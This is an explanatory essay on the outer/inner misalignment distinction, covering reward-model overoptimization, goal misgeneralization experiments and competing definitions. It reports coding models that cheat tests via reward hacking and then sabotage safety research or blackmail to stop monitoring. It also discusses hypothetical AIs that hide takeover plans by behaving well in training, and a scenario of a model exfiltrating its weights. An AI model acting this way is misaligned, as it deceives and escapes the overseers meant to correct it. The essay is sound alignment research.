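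A reward model can also stay accurate while the policy shifts, and the policy's new answers are a problem only if the reward model gets them wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on rewards from a judge model that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. It checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key that the judge never saw. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy. So the policy did not learn to exploit the judge, at least in a short run on questions with definite answers.

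### Collecting fresh judgements

More comparisons of the base policy's answers may never correct a reward model's errors on a later policy's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that if the model can't represent the judges' preferences exactly, unlimited data from the base policy give the best approximation for that policy's answers. This approximation is generally not the best one for another policy's answers.

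As a remedy, they refit the reward model on the old judgements, giving more weight to a comparison if the current policy is more likely than the base policy to produce the two answers in it. In a summarization task with a small model, the share of summaries that the gold model rated above a reference summary rose from 62.9 to 73.6 percent.

Much of that gain may come from another change in the method, which penalizes movement away from the most recent policy instead of the base policy. In a single-run comparison, the standard method won 59.6 percent of the time, the new penalty alone 67.5 percent and the full method 71.7 percent. So about two-thirds of the improvement came without any change to the reward model. Reweighting also can't help with an answer that the old data don't contain. In the three-answer example, 1,000 comparisons of the base policy's answers have only an 18 percent chance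 of including the odd answer.

Developers can instead ask judges about the current policy's answers. This adds those answers to the reward model's training distribution and replaces a guess about the judges' opinion with their actual judgement. In the example, a policy that picks the best of 10,000 samples gives the odd answer 63 percent of the time. In 1,000 new comparisons, judges would choose between the odd answer and the good one about 465 times, which would be ample evidence for a refitted reward model to learn that the odd answer is worse.

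New judgements can also change the diagnosis. If the judges reject the rambling answers but the refitted reward model still scores them highly, the network has failed to fit the new judgements, and unfamiliar data no longer explains the error. If the judges like the rambling answers, their preferences differ from what the designers want, and the reward model has learned those preferences correctly.

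Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of repeating the process. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. The sum is d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd log k more than a single round would give. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. They assumed that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up, and they expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

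In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of judges. In each round, the gold model compared answers that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. At a KL divergence above about 200, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the score stayed positive for every method that used repeated rounds when the policy restarted from the base policy each round.

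Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. This makes the reward model's training distribution a mixture of several policies' answers, which raises the question of what proportions to use. Restarting the policy also helped. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model. The new judgements are always slightly out of date, because they concern the previous round's policy and the policy changes again in the next round.

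### Treating the whole pipeline as one specification

We can avoid choosing between the two training runs by treating the judges' instructions, their comparisons and the finished reward model as a single specification. If the reward model rewards rambling, the specification was wrong and the failure is outer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, similarly counts rubrics, prompts, thresholds and the methods for combining scores as part of the reward function, and recommends that developers record them all with the reward model. This broad definition suits an audit because each of these affects the reward that the policy receives.

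The drawback of the single-specification view is that a specification then includes things nobody specified. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues find in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* that reward models that perform similarly on familiar data can differ greatly in other respects. Two teams could use the same judges, instructions and comparisons, and still get reward models that score rambling answers differently because of a different random seed. On that view, one team specified the task correctly and the other didn't, although they made all the same decisions.

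With repeated rounds, the specification also depends on the policy it scores, because the policy's answers determine what the judges see next. An answer that scored high in the first round may score low in the second. Nobody could write this specification down before training started. The single label also doesn't show whether the judges liked rambling or the network wrongly inferred that they did.

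It's also unclear where the specification should end. If it includes the reward model's training, it could include the policy's training as well, and then no failure would be inner. Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the specification has no natural end point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. It found that performance followed the same curve, d(α − β log d), that Gao and colleagues had reported for reinforcement learning.

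If the comparisons are correct, a policy trained directly on them has received only good feedback and generalized badly from it, so its failure is inner by the feedback test. A policy trained on the same comparisons through a reward model could fail in the same way, but its failure would be outer if the reward model gave the bad behaviour high scores. The directly trained policy also does very well by its implied reward function, but that is not a good reason to call its failure outer too. Every policy does well by some reward function, so the same reasoning would make every failure outer.

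## Sorting failures by what would have prevented them

Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* offers a way to classify failures without working out what reward they would receive. The reward for a test situation has no effect on a system that has stopped learning. The system's behavior there depends on the rewards it received in training and on its inductive biases, meaning a learner's built-in tendency to favor some solutions that fit the data over others. Ngo calls a failure outer if incorrect training rewards were its main cause, and inner if inductive biases were.

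To make this more exact, Ngo suggests estimating how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. A failure is outer to the extent that modest changes would have prevented it, and inner to the extent that inductive biases would have caused it to persist despite them. The CoastRunners boat's failure is clearly outer, because removing the points for the lagoon's targets would have prevented it.

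The two lava robots always get the same label under this criterion, because they received the same rewards in training, where Designer A's +100 was never used.

### What counts as a modest change

Inductive biases can favour an unwanted goal. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a proxy (a stand-in for the intended goal) if the proxy relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. For example, collecting keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests.

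Ngo expects very capable systems to be strongly biased towards unwanted goals. A system with almost any such goal could earn full reward in training by acting deceptively. It could also extend its goals to unfamiliar tasks in many ways, and its designers would have little control over how it did so. Even a small gap between its goals and people's preferences could lead it to pursue harmful subgoals. Correcting individual rewards wouldn't help much against a deceptive system, because it would already behave well in training and its rewards would contain no obvious mistakes.

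The failures designers can correct also change over time. Ngo notes that rewards usually depend only on behaviour, but some speculative proposals would also base them on a network's internal activity. If those worked, designers could have penalized the scheming AI in the pull-request quiz for its plans, and its failure would count as outer. Ngo considers this an advantage, because turning an inner failure into an outer one that people can see is a step towards fixing it. But it also means a failure's label can change years after training ended, when someone invents a better way to assign rewards.

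Ngo puts reward tampering in a category of its own. If the hardware that issues rewards is easy to hack and an agent learns to hack it, neither "outer misalignment" nor "inner misalignment" seems like the right label.

Rohin Shah thinks that looking for the main cause is better than the other tests, at least for informal thinking, but objects that it is hard to make precise because there is often no single root cause. Suppose a model becomes dishonest after training in which 50 of 10,000 ratings favoured a lie. Correcting those ratings would have prevented the dishonesty, and so would starting from a different network. Deciding which was the main cause requires judging which change is smaller, but there is no common unit for comparing a change to the ratings with a change of network.

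### Tracing a failure to its training data

Ngo suggests that data attribution could measure how far the rewards were responsible. These techniques estimate how much each training example contributed to something a model does. The most direct version, usually too expensive in practice, is to retrain without the example. If M(D) is how often a model misbehaves after training on the dataset D, the contribution of example i is

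M(D) − M(D without i).

The same subtraction works for a group of examples. If a model misbehaves in 12 percent of test cases, but in only 4 percent after retraining without five bad ratings, those ratings account for 8 of the 12 percentage points. Ngo would call that a clear outer failure, because a few examples that were easy to correct had a big effect.

Removing examples one at a time can miss the cause. If 1,000 ratings all reward the same trick, a model trained without one of them will probably still learn it from the other 999, so each rating seems to contribute nothing. The analyst has to consider removing all 1,000 together.

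A training example can also contribute heavily to a failure without being a mistake. The CoinRun agent learned to run right because the coin was at the right-hand end of its training levels. Every reward in those levels was correct, so attribution would lead back to examples that nobody would want to change. Levels with the coin elsewhere could have prevented this, but attribution can't measure the effect of examples that weren't in the data. To measure that effect, researchers have to add the missing examples and train again.

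### Changing the levels under a fixed reward rule

Langosco and colleagues did this for CoinRun by varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Moving the coin in just 2 percent of levels (about 2,000, if they used their usual 100,000) made the agents much better at going for it when it was in a new place, and moving it more often helped further. They counted agents that died or got stuck separately, so that a lack of skill wouldn't be mistaken for a wrong goal.

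They also estimated how often an agent that ignored coins would run into one by accident. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin missed fewer coins than this estimate implied. It may have learned a weak attraction to coins, which the extra levels may have strengthened in the other agents.

A maze experiment gave a less encouraging result. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, and they varied the region's size from 1 to 16. With larger regions, going to the corner did not always lead to the cheese, even in training. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising. It suggests that agents can keep relying on location despite a fair amount of contrary evidence.

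Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how much contrary evidence it takes in three small maze games. In each, they varied the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10:

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
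| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. The share needed could serve as a rough measure of a learner's bias towards a proxy, and by that measure the bias towards the corner was about ten times as strong as the bias towards the dish.

The share also depends on the training method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that choose levels by regret, the best return an agent could have earned in a level minus the return it did earn. A mouse that runs to an empty corner misses the reward for the cheese, so its regret is high. The methods store such levels and train on them more often. In the corner game, all of them produced mice that went for the cheese when only 1 percent of the original levels had it outside the corner.

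The most advanced method also made new levels by editing old ones, and it used the best possible return in each. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested. When it instead estimated the best return from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Agents in that game seldom earned a high return by luck in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the best return in those levels and often chose the wrong levels.

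Shah and colleagues fixed a wrong goal by lengthening the training episodes, without designing any new levels. In the game with apples, shields and monsters, their agent trained on 25-step episodes collected too many shields once the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step and 200-step episodes behaved almost identically to each other, and once no monsters were left, they picked up shields at about the rate of an agent that moves at random. Episodes of 100 steps were long enough for the agent to experience a board without monsters, where collecting shields takes time away from collecting apples.

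### A new situation brings its own reward

The reward rule stayed the same in these experiments, but the rewards the agents received changed. Moving the coin to the middle of a level adds a reward of 10 in the middle and a reward of 0 for running to the end. A longer episode adds rewards from a board without monsters. One edit can therefore be both a data fix and a reward fix.

This matters because Ngo's criterion doesn't specify what counts as changing the training rewards. If designers may change only the reward values in existing levels, no modest change would have prevented the original CoinRun agent's failure, since any reward for reaching the coin was also a reward for reaching the end of the level. The failure then counts as inner, which is the usual verdict. If designers may also add or alter levels, altering 2 percent of them would have largely prevented the failure, which then looks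 outer.

The lava example shows why it helps to keep the two kinds of edit apart. Designer A's table gives +100 for lava and designer B's gives −100, and no training level contains any. If the designers retrain after making one or both edits, and if training on lava works as it should, the results are:

| Change before retraining | Designer A's robot | Designer B's robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | Crosses lava | Crosses lava |
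| Correct the table | Crosses lava | No correction needed |
| Add levels with lava | Seeks out lava | Goes round lava |
| Correct the table and add levels with lava | Goes round lava | Same as adding levels |

Adding lava levels fixes B's robot but makes A's robot worse. Currently, A's robot crosses lava only because the lava is on the way to the target. In a simulator where lava does no damage, A's retrained robot could earn 2,000 by stepping back and forth between lava tiles 20 times, and might never go to the target.

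So the unused entry for lava can predict which repair will work, even though it didn't cause the failure. This makes the score test useful for predicting the effect of further training on the same situation. If the test classes the failure as outer, that training would reinforce it or lead to something worse, but if the failure is inner, the training should help.

The size of the score difference matters too. Suppose 2 percent of the new levels contain the lava field from the earlier example, where the detour scores 2. With an entry of −100, crossing scores −193, so a robot that learns to take the detour gains 195 points in each of those levels, or an average of 3.9 points across all the new levels. With an entry of −3, crossing scores 1, so the robot gains only 1 point in each of those levels, or an average of 0.02. Both failures are inner by the score test, but training may never correct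 the second one.

The forecast requires a reward for the new situation, and with language models someone usually has to choose that reward. The 2026 post *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends training on high-stakes decisions that a chatbot would rarely face. In one example, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the network) out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. To train on this scenario, the developer must first decide which answer to reward.

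The post compares such cases to teaching a network to recognize forks. If the training images show forks with three to five tines, a two-tined object is unfamiliar in an important way, even if it is otherwise ordinary. Adding two-tined objects to the training set would help, but someone would first have to decide whether they are forks.

Broader training could also backfire. Developers might train a model to seek power ruthlessly and to reason well, then add examples in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant that would never seek power. *Broadening the training set for alignment* predicts that a strong reasoner would eventually notice the conflict and decide it had been mistaken about its goals. The added examples would have been rewarded correctly, but most of the training would have favoured seeking power.

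### Goals left over from earlier training

The order of training can matter, as well as its content. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. An agent might learn to find a black diamond in the first stage and a red cross in the second, with each stage lasting 3 million steps. The agent received +1 for reaching its current goal and −0.1 for every other step.

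They trained 108 agents in this way, 12 with one stage and 96 with two. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. Each agent attempted each of the 276 possible pairs 100 times, including pairs with a colour and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and turned the scores into probabilities of choosing one object over another, with the same formula that developers use to fit reward models to judges' comparisons. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency, since the rewards concerned only the goal object.

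Shape influenced the choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. But in the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on yellow lines preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so colour mattered more than shape. It would be hard to use a general rule about inductive biases to predict which feature an agent will learn.

Agents also kept some of what they valued in the first stage, even if the second stage never rewarded it. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red ring and then a red cross cared less about crosses than if its first goal had been a black ring. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

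The order of training stages is hard to fit into a criterion that recognizes only two causes of failure. Two agents can start with the same inductive biases and receive the same kinds of reward for the same goals, yet end up with different goals because their training stages came in a different order. If one of them then fails, reversing the stages might have prevented the failure, but doing so neither corrects a reward nor changes the agent's initial biases. One could count everything learned in the first stage as a bias that the agent brings to the second, but then whether the failure counts as outer or inner would depend on which stage the analyst calls "training".

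Brown and Young also developed a method for predicting an agent's preferences from its training history. They represent what the agent values by a few numbers and simulate how training would change them. For a goal with no other object present, the simulated training raises

p + τh(p),

where p is the probability that the agent reaches the goal and h(p) is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. A larger τ represents an agent that pursues its goal less reliably. If h uses natural logarithms, the best p is 1/(1 + exp(−1/τ)), which is about 99 percent for τ = 0.2 and 88 percent for τ = 0.5.

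The method made good predictions on a larger set of 298 agents, including for types of training history it hadn't been fitted to. A tool like this would make Ngo's criterion much easier to apply, because an analyst could estimate the effect of different training without running it. So far the method has worked only for small mazes with two dozen kinds of object.

### Stopping a bad habit from spreading

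Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated situations. The most reliable remedy MacDiarmid's team tested was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes the cheating as acceptable.

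*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The experiments used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers. The prompt contained hints about both tricks.

They compared four ways of training:

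- In ordinary training, cheating earned reward and nothing in the prompt excused it.
- In the patched version, neither trick worked.
- With inoculation prompting, the tricks worked, and the prompt called reward hacking aligned behaviour in this case.
- In the version with added documents, the model first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. It then went through ordinary training.

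The researchers measured misalignment outside these coding problems by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for bad behaviour. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague so that its own trading programme would expand.

| Training | Did cheating earn reward? | Did the model learn to cheat? | Misalignment elsewhere |
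|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes | Raised, at 0.25 to 0.36 per run |
| Patched | No | No | Low |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Yes | Low, much like models that never cheated |
| Added documents | Yes | Yes | Highest, at 0.37 to 0.55 per run |

The cheating is outer under any of the tests, since it earned reward in training. Nobody rewarded the blackmail, and a sensible reward function would have punished it, so it would count as inner under the score test. But patching the coding tests, which changes the training rewards, would largely have prevented the extra misbehaviour. Under Ngo's criterion, the blackmail is therefore outer to a considerable extent, because of mistaken rewards in a different kind of task.

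Inoculation prompting complicates this verdict. It prevented the wider misalignment while leaving the rewards for cheating in place, which suggests that the cause was how the model generalized from those rewards. Either change was enough on its own. This is a measured example of Shah's objection, and more data about the same model wouldn't show whether the rewards or the generalization was the real cause.

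The result for inoculation prompting may not hold everywhere. Jose and Stastny mention that a team at the UK AI Security Institute, using its own training environments, found no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

The documents failed, even though they had seemed to work before the coding training. At that point the model described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debate and judged its own cheating more kindly. It still became more misaligned than the models trained without them. Adding the documents also raised its score on the blackmail test before it had learned to cheat.

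Jose and Stastny suggest that the model already associated reward hacking with being misaligned, and that the documents strengthened this association instead of replacing it. To check whether documents could affect later training, they wrote about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents before learning to reward hack gave more answers that judged actions by their consequences, while learning to reward hack without them had made no meaningful difference. New associations may be easier to add than old ones are to remove, though the researchers tested only one model and one set of coding tasks.

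An association of this sort is one of the biases the model brings to its coding training, so on Ngo's account it counts towards an inner failure. But it presumably came from the text the model was trained on earlier. Some of a language model's "built-in" leanings result from other people's choices about data.

### How far added alignment data carries

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested documents on a larger scale. Midtraining is an extra stage between a model's initial training on text and its later training with rewards. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action in a difficult situation, trained another on the same number about AIs that choose the wrong one, and skipped this stage for the third. They then trained all three on mathematics,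 coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the version trained on documents about good AIs did best and the version trained on documents about bad AIs did worst, as expected. The gap was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents.

In more realistic conversations, both kinds of document led to similar results, at least as good as those of the version with no documents. The version trained on documents about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being but worse on a blackmail test. When the models acted as agents, for instance on impossible coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that either kind of document may have made alignment more prominent for the model. The documents' message had less effect as the tests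 became less like the documents.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, also at OpenAI, got much wider effects by adding rewards as well. They replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations from fields such as health, law and engineering, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing power.

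The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3. It also refused more often on the alignment tests, in 23.9 percent of cases compared with 13.2 percent for the other model. Refusals don't explain most of the gain, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

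To separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of the rewards, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained with the original rewards improved significantly on seven. Adding the situations did little unless the rewards in them favoured the right behaviour, just as adding lava levels does not help designer A with the wrong table.

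The comparison doesn't show that the rewards would have been enough without the new conversations. That would require the missing combination in this table:

| | Usual rewards or general helpfulness | Rewards for beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Usual data | Comparison model | Not tested |
| 5% new conversations | No significant gain | Gain on most tests |

Another of their experiments comes close to filling the gap. They replaced 5 percent of the data with conversations that resembled the usual health training data, but rewarded beneficial traits in them. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Although the new conversations had nothing to do with code, the model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, closing about 31 percent of the distance to a perfect score. To that extent, the comparison model's cheating was outer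 misalignment by Ngo's criterion, since different rewards in a small part of its training would have reduced it.

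## Whether the split belongs to the problem or to the analyst

If "outer" and "inner" describe the failure itself, reasonable definitions should mostly agree on which failures are which. If they describe the analyst's choices, the same failure should get different labels under different definitions. Seven failures and five definitions from the earlier sections are enough to check which is the case.

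Each definition is a labelling convention, meaning a stated choice of reward function, distribution and test:

- Score: the failure is outer if the reward function gives the bad behaviour a high score in the situation where it happens, and inner if it gives a low one.
- Feedback: the failure is outer if training rewarded bad outputs, and inner if all the training rewards were correct.
- Wentworth: the failure is outer if some policy that is optimal in training behaves badly in use. Only imperfect optimization produces inner failures.
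- Hubinger: the failure is outer if some policy that is optimal on training and deployment data together is misaligned. The table counts the rest as inner, although Hubinger himself keeps that word for mesa-optimizers.
- Prevention: the failure is outer if modest changes to the training rewards would have prevented it, and inner if it would have persisted.

| Failure | Score | Feedback | Wentworth | Hubinger | Prevention |
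|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Outer | Outer | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| CoinRun agent | Inner | Inner | Outer | Inner | Depends |
| Robot A (+100 for lava) | Outer | Inner | Outer | Outer | Depends |
| Robot B (−100 for lava) | Inner | Inner | Outer | Inner | Depends |
| Pull requests, Scenario 1 | Undefined | Inner | Outer | Undefined | Unknown |
| Pull requests, Scenario 2 | Undefined | Inner | Outer | Undefined | Inner |
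| Birth control | Inner | Inner | Outer | Inner | Depends |

"Depends" means the failure is inner if designers may change only the rewards in existing training situations, and outer if they may also add situations. "Undefined" means the convention gives no answer until someone chooses a reading of the reward function. "Unknown" means the convention is clear enough, but the story leaves out a fact needed to apply it.

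### How the cells come out

The boat earned points for circling during training, and no other behavior would have earned more. Removing those points would have stopped the circling, so the failure counts as a fault in the reward under every convention.

The CoinRun agent's training rewards were all correct, and a policy that maximized the reward on every possible level would fetch the coin. Under Wentworth's convention, the failure is still outer, because no policy could have earned more reward in training than running right did. Both lava robots' failures are outer under this convention for the same reason. Only the score and Hubinger conventions take into account the tables' entries for lava, so only they distinguish A from B.

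In the pull-request scenarios, the score convention and Hubinger's convention both depend on the reward for a useless print statement on a human farm, which the quiz doesn't specify. Hubinger's rule that deception is always an inner failure doesn't determine that reward, because a deceptive system loses reward by misbehaving only if the reward function punishes farms. Wentworth, by contrast, argues in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that, given perfect optimization, deception is always an outer failure, because the objective gave its highest value to a system that behaves badly.

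We can't tell from Scenario 1 how the AI would have responded to different rewards, so we don't know whether they would have prevented the failure. In Scenario 2, the AI was already planning its takeover and behaving well to hide it, so changing the rewards for its behaviour would probably have done little to prevent the takeover.

LessWrong's reference page *Inner Alignment* calls birth control a failure of inner alignment, while Wentworth calls it a failure of outer alignment. Evolution has no intentions, so people who use the example treat reproductive fitness as both the reward and the intended goal. Behaviour then can't be bad and still score highly, which the score convention requires for an outer failure. As for prevention, selection probably would have acted against a taste for contraceptives if they had been common among our ancestors, but it couldn't act against a taste that nobody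 had.

### Which labels stay put

Only the boat example has the same label throughout the table. Bad behaviour that training rewarded is not always outer misalignment.

Suppose finishing the course had been worth 1,500 points and circling in the lagoon 1,000, but the boat had got stuck in the lagoon anyway. Training still rewarded circling, so the failure is outer by the feedback convention. It is probably outer by the prevention convention too, because removing the lagoon's points might well have sent the boat round the course. But the highest-scoring policy now finishes the race, so Wentworth would blame imperfect optimization, and Hubinger would call the reward function outer aligned. The score convention gives no clear answer, because nobody has said whether 1,000 out of 1,500 is high. So a failure is clearly outer when training rewarded the bad behaviour and the reward function also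 favoured it over everything else.

The six other failures all happened in situations that training didn't cover. Wentworth's convention labels them all outer and the feedback convention labels them all inner, so neither convention distinguishes between them, though neither leaves any cells undefined. The score and Hubinger conventions distinguish between some of them but leave some cells undefined, because they rely on rewards for situations that training never reached.

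*Outer vs inner misalignment* points out that applying the original reward function to a new environment makes sense when the change is small, as when a Go program trained against an AI plays a human. But the most worrying alignment failures involve much larger changes, and there may be many reasonable ways to extend a reward function to such different environments.

### The case for bookkeeping

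The best argument that the split belongs only to the analyst uses the two lava robots. The robots are identical, but under the score and Hubinger conventions A's failure is outer and B's is inner. Identical systems share every property that belongs to the systems themselves, so the label isn't one of those properties.

In CoinRun, the label changes from inner to outer when the analyst switches to Wentworth's convention, even though the agent, the game and the program for computing rewards stay the same. The label therefore depends on the analyst's convention, not just on the system and its table. No further investigation of the agent or the game would settle which label is right.

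Some of the boundaries are also definitional choices. Ngo counts competent, low-scoring behaviour as inner misalignment only if the behaviour is also undesirable, and explains in a footnote that this keeps the categories from overlapping. Without that condition, a system could be inner misaligned while doing exactly what people want.

Rohin Shah, who gave researchers the pull-request quiz, drew a practical conclusion from problems like these: don't try to sort arbitrary failures into outer and inner. He accepts that the boat and CoinRun are clean examples, but thinks many failures won't fit either category. He finds the ideas more useful for structuring a plan, roughly as follows:

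1. Decide what counts as good feedback.
2. Build a process that gives good feedback on what the AI does.
3. Look for new situations in which the AI would behave badly, and fix the problem by adding them to training or changing the network's design.

Step 2 resembles outer alignment and step 3 inner alignment, but Shah would still avoid both terms because they seem to mislead people. He would instead talk about the quality of the feedback, the distribution of the data, and what the model knows that its overseers don't.

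This works well for the cases in the table. The boat had bad feedback. CoinRun had good feedback, but its training data never separated the coin from the end of the level. Both lava robots had good feedback but no lava in training, and robot A's table also contains an error that training never used. In Scenario 2, the AI knew about a plan that the programmers didn't. These descriptions stay the same under either convention, and each gives a designer more useful information than "outer" or "inner" would.

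But Shah's vocabulary still relies on conventions. Whether the feedback in Scenario 2 was good depends on whether good feedback has to take the AI's reasons into account. That choice is now part of step 1 of the plan, where someone at least has to make it openly.

### Dividing up the responsibilities

Chris Leong, who writes about AI alignment, suggested in 2024 that the confusion comes from applying the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" to narrow AI. As Leong understands the history, people first used them for artificial general intelligence, where outer alignment meant writing down a reward that captures all of human values and inner alignment meant getting those values into the AI.

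Suppose a narrow question-answering system, rewarded for correct answers, kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. A reward function that penalized kidnapping would have prevented this, which suggests outer misalignment. But rewarding correct answers seems exactly right for such a system, and intuitively it should have learned not to kidnap anyone without being told, which suggests inner misalignment.

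Leong's solution is to decide beforehand what the reward function has to cover and what the training process has to cover. The failure is outer if the reward function has to cover kidnapping, and inner if it only has to cover answers.

The conventions in the table can be read as different ways of assigning responsibility to the reward designer. Under the feedback convention, the designer is responsible only for situations that come up in training. Hubinger's convention extends that responsibility to every situation the system will meet. Wentworth's also makes the designer responsible for choosing the training situations, and leaves only the optimization to someone else.

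A company with one team for rewards and another for training levels could use Leong's proposal as it stands. After a failure, the teams could use the label to identify which of them had been responsible for preventing it. The label would then depend on how the teams had agreed to divide responsibility, and they could have agreed on a different division.

Leong thinks the ambiguity disappears for a general AI, because everything is then within the reward function's scope. That seems too optimistic. If we made programmers responsible for what happens on human farms, we would know whom to blame for a bad reward there, but we still wouldn't know what reward their merge button would have produced.

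One reply to Leong was that people mix up two uses of the terms, and Leong accepted this as probably the better diagnosis. "Inner misalignment" sometimes refers to a threat, in which an AI pursues bad objectives whether or not its rewards were faulty, while "inner alignment" sometimes refers to one half of a particular plan for making AI safe. The difference matters because people can address the threat without carrying out the plan, for example through AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned.

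### The case that labels state facts

The argument from identical systems doesn't show that the label is the analyst's choice, because a label can depend on things outside the system and still be true or false. A forged banknote could match a real one atom for atom, but it would still be counterfeit because of who made it, and the police could be wrong about which note was forged.

Once someone states a convention, classifying a failure under it is usually a matter of fact. For example, it is a mistake to call the CoinRun agent's failure outer by the score convention, and running the game's code would prove it. The banknote comparison has a weakness, though, because a note's origin explains how it came to exist, whereas the lava entry played no part in producing either robot.

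There are also clear cases, where few researchers would want to swap the labels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses two of them to explain the two-way split to policymakers. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Its example of misgeneralization is the coin case.

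There is also a mathematical result that favours keeping some version of the distinction. Suppose an agent learns to say whether code is correct, and an engineer's verdicts supply the reward. The agent might learn to report its own best guess. Or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say, which gives different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call an agent of this kind an evaluation simulator, and they prove two things about it:

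- If the engineer makes mistakes during training, and an agent could learn the pattern of those mistakes, then every agent that does as well as possible by the engineer's verdicts is an evaluation simulator.
- If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents.

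The finished agent could be the same in both cases. By the feedback convention, its dishonesty is outer misalignment if the engineer made mistakes and inner misalignment if the engineer made none. The labels reflect a real difference in what training could have produced. No fully capable agent could have come out honest if the feedback contained learnable mistakes, but with perfect feedback one could have, and a training method that favoured honesty might have produced it.

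Labels can also point to different repairs. Adding lava levels helps robot B and makes robot A worse, and the score label predicts which robot will improve. But the label doesn't always identify the best repair. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post defined an inner failure as one where the objective was fine but the training data led elsewhere, and acknowledged that changing the objective might sometimes be the easier fix. Another aligned objective might have a best policy that is simpler to find. The failure would then be classed as a data problem, though the sensible repair would be to change the reward.

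### Relative but not arbitrary

The floor above the ground floor is called the first floor in Britain and the second floor in the United States. The choice of numbering is arbitrary because both systems distinguish the same floors and anyone can translate between them.

The labelling conventions carry different information, so one can be better than another for a given purpose. For example, the failures of robots A and B are both inner by the feedback convention but get different labels by the score convention. The score convention is better for finding out whether more training on the same situation will help, and the feedback convention is better for checking whether the people giving feedback did their job. Wentworth's convention is for judging, before deployment, whether good performance in training is enough to rely on, and a "no" is useful even if it is nearly always the answer.

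Ngo takes a similar view, and encourages researchers to get comfortable switching between definitions because each guides their thinking differently. He thinks the score convention is best for connecting with mainstream machine learning, but expects that relying on it too much would focus attention on the failures of existing systems rather than those of more goal-directed future ones.

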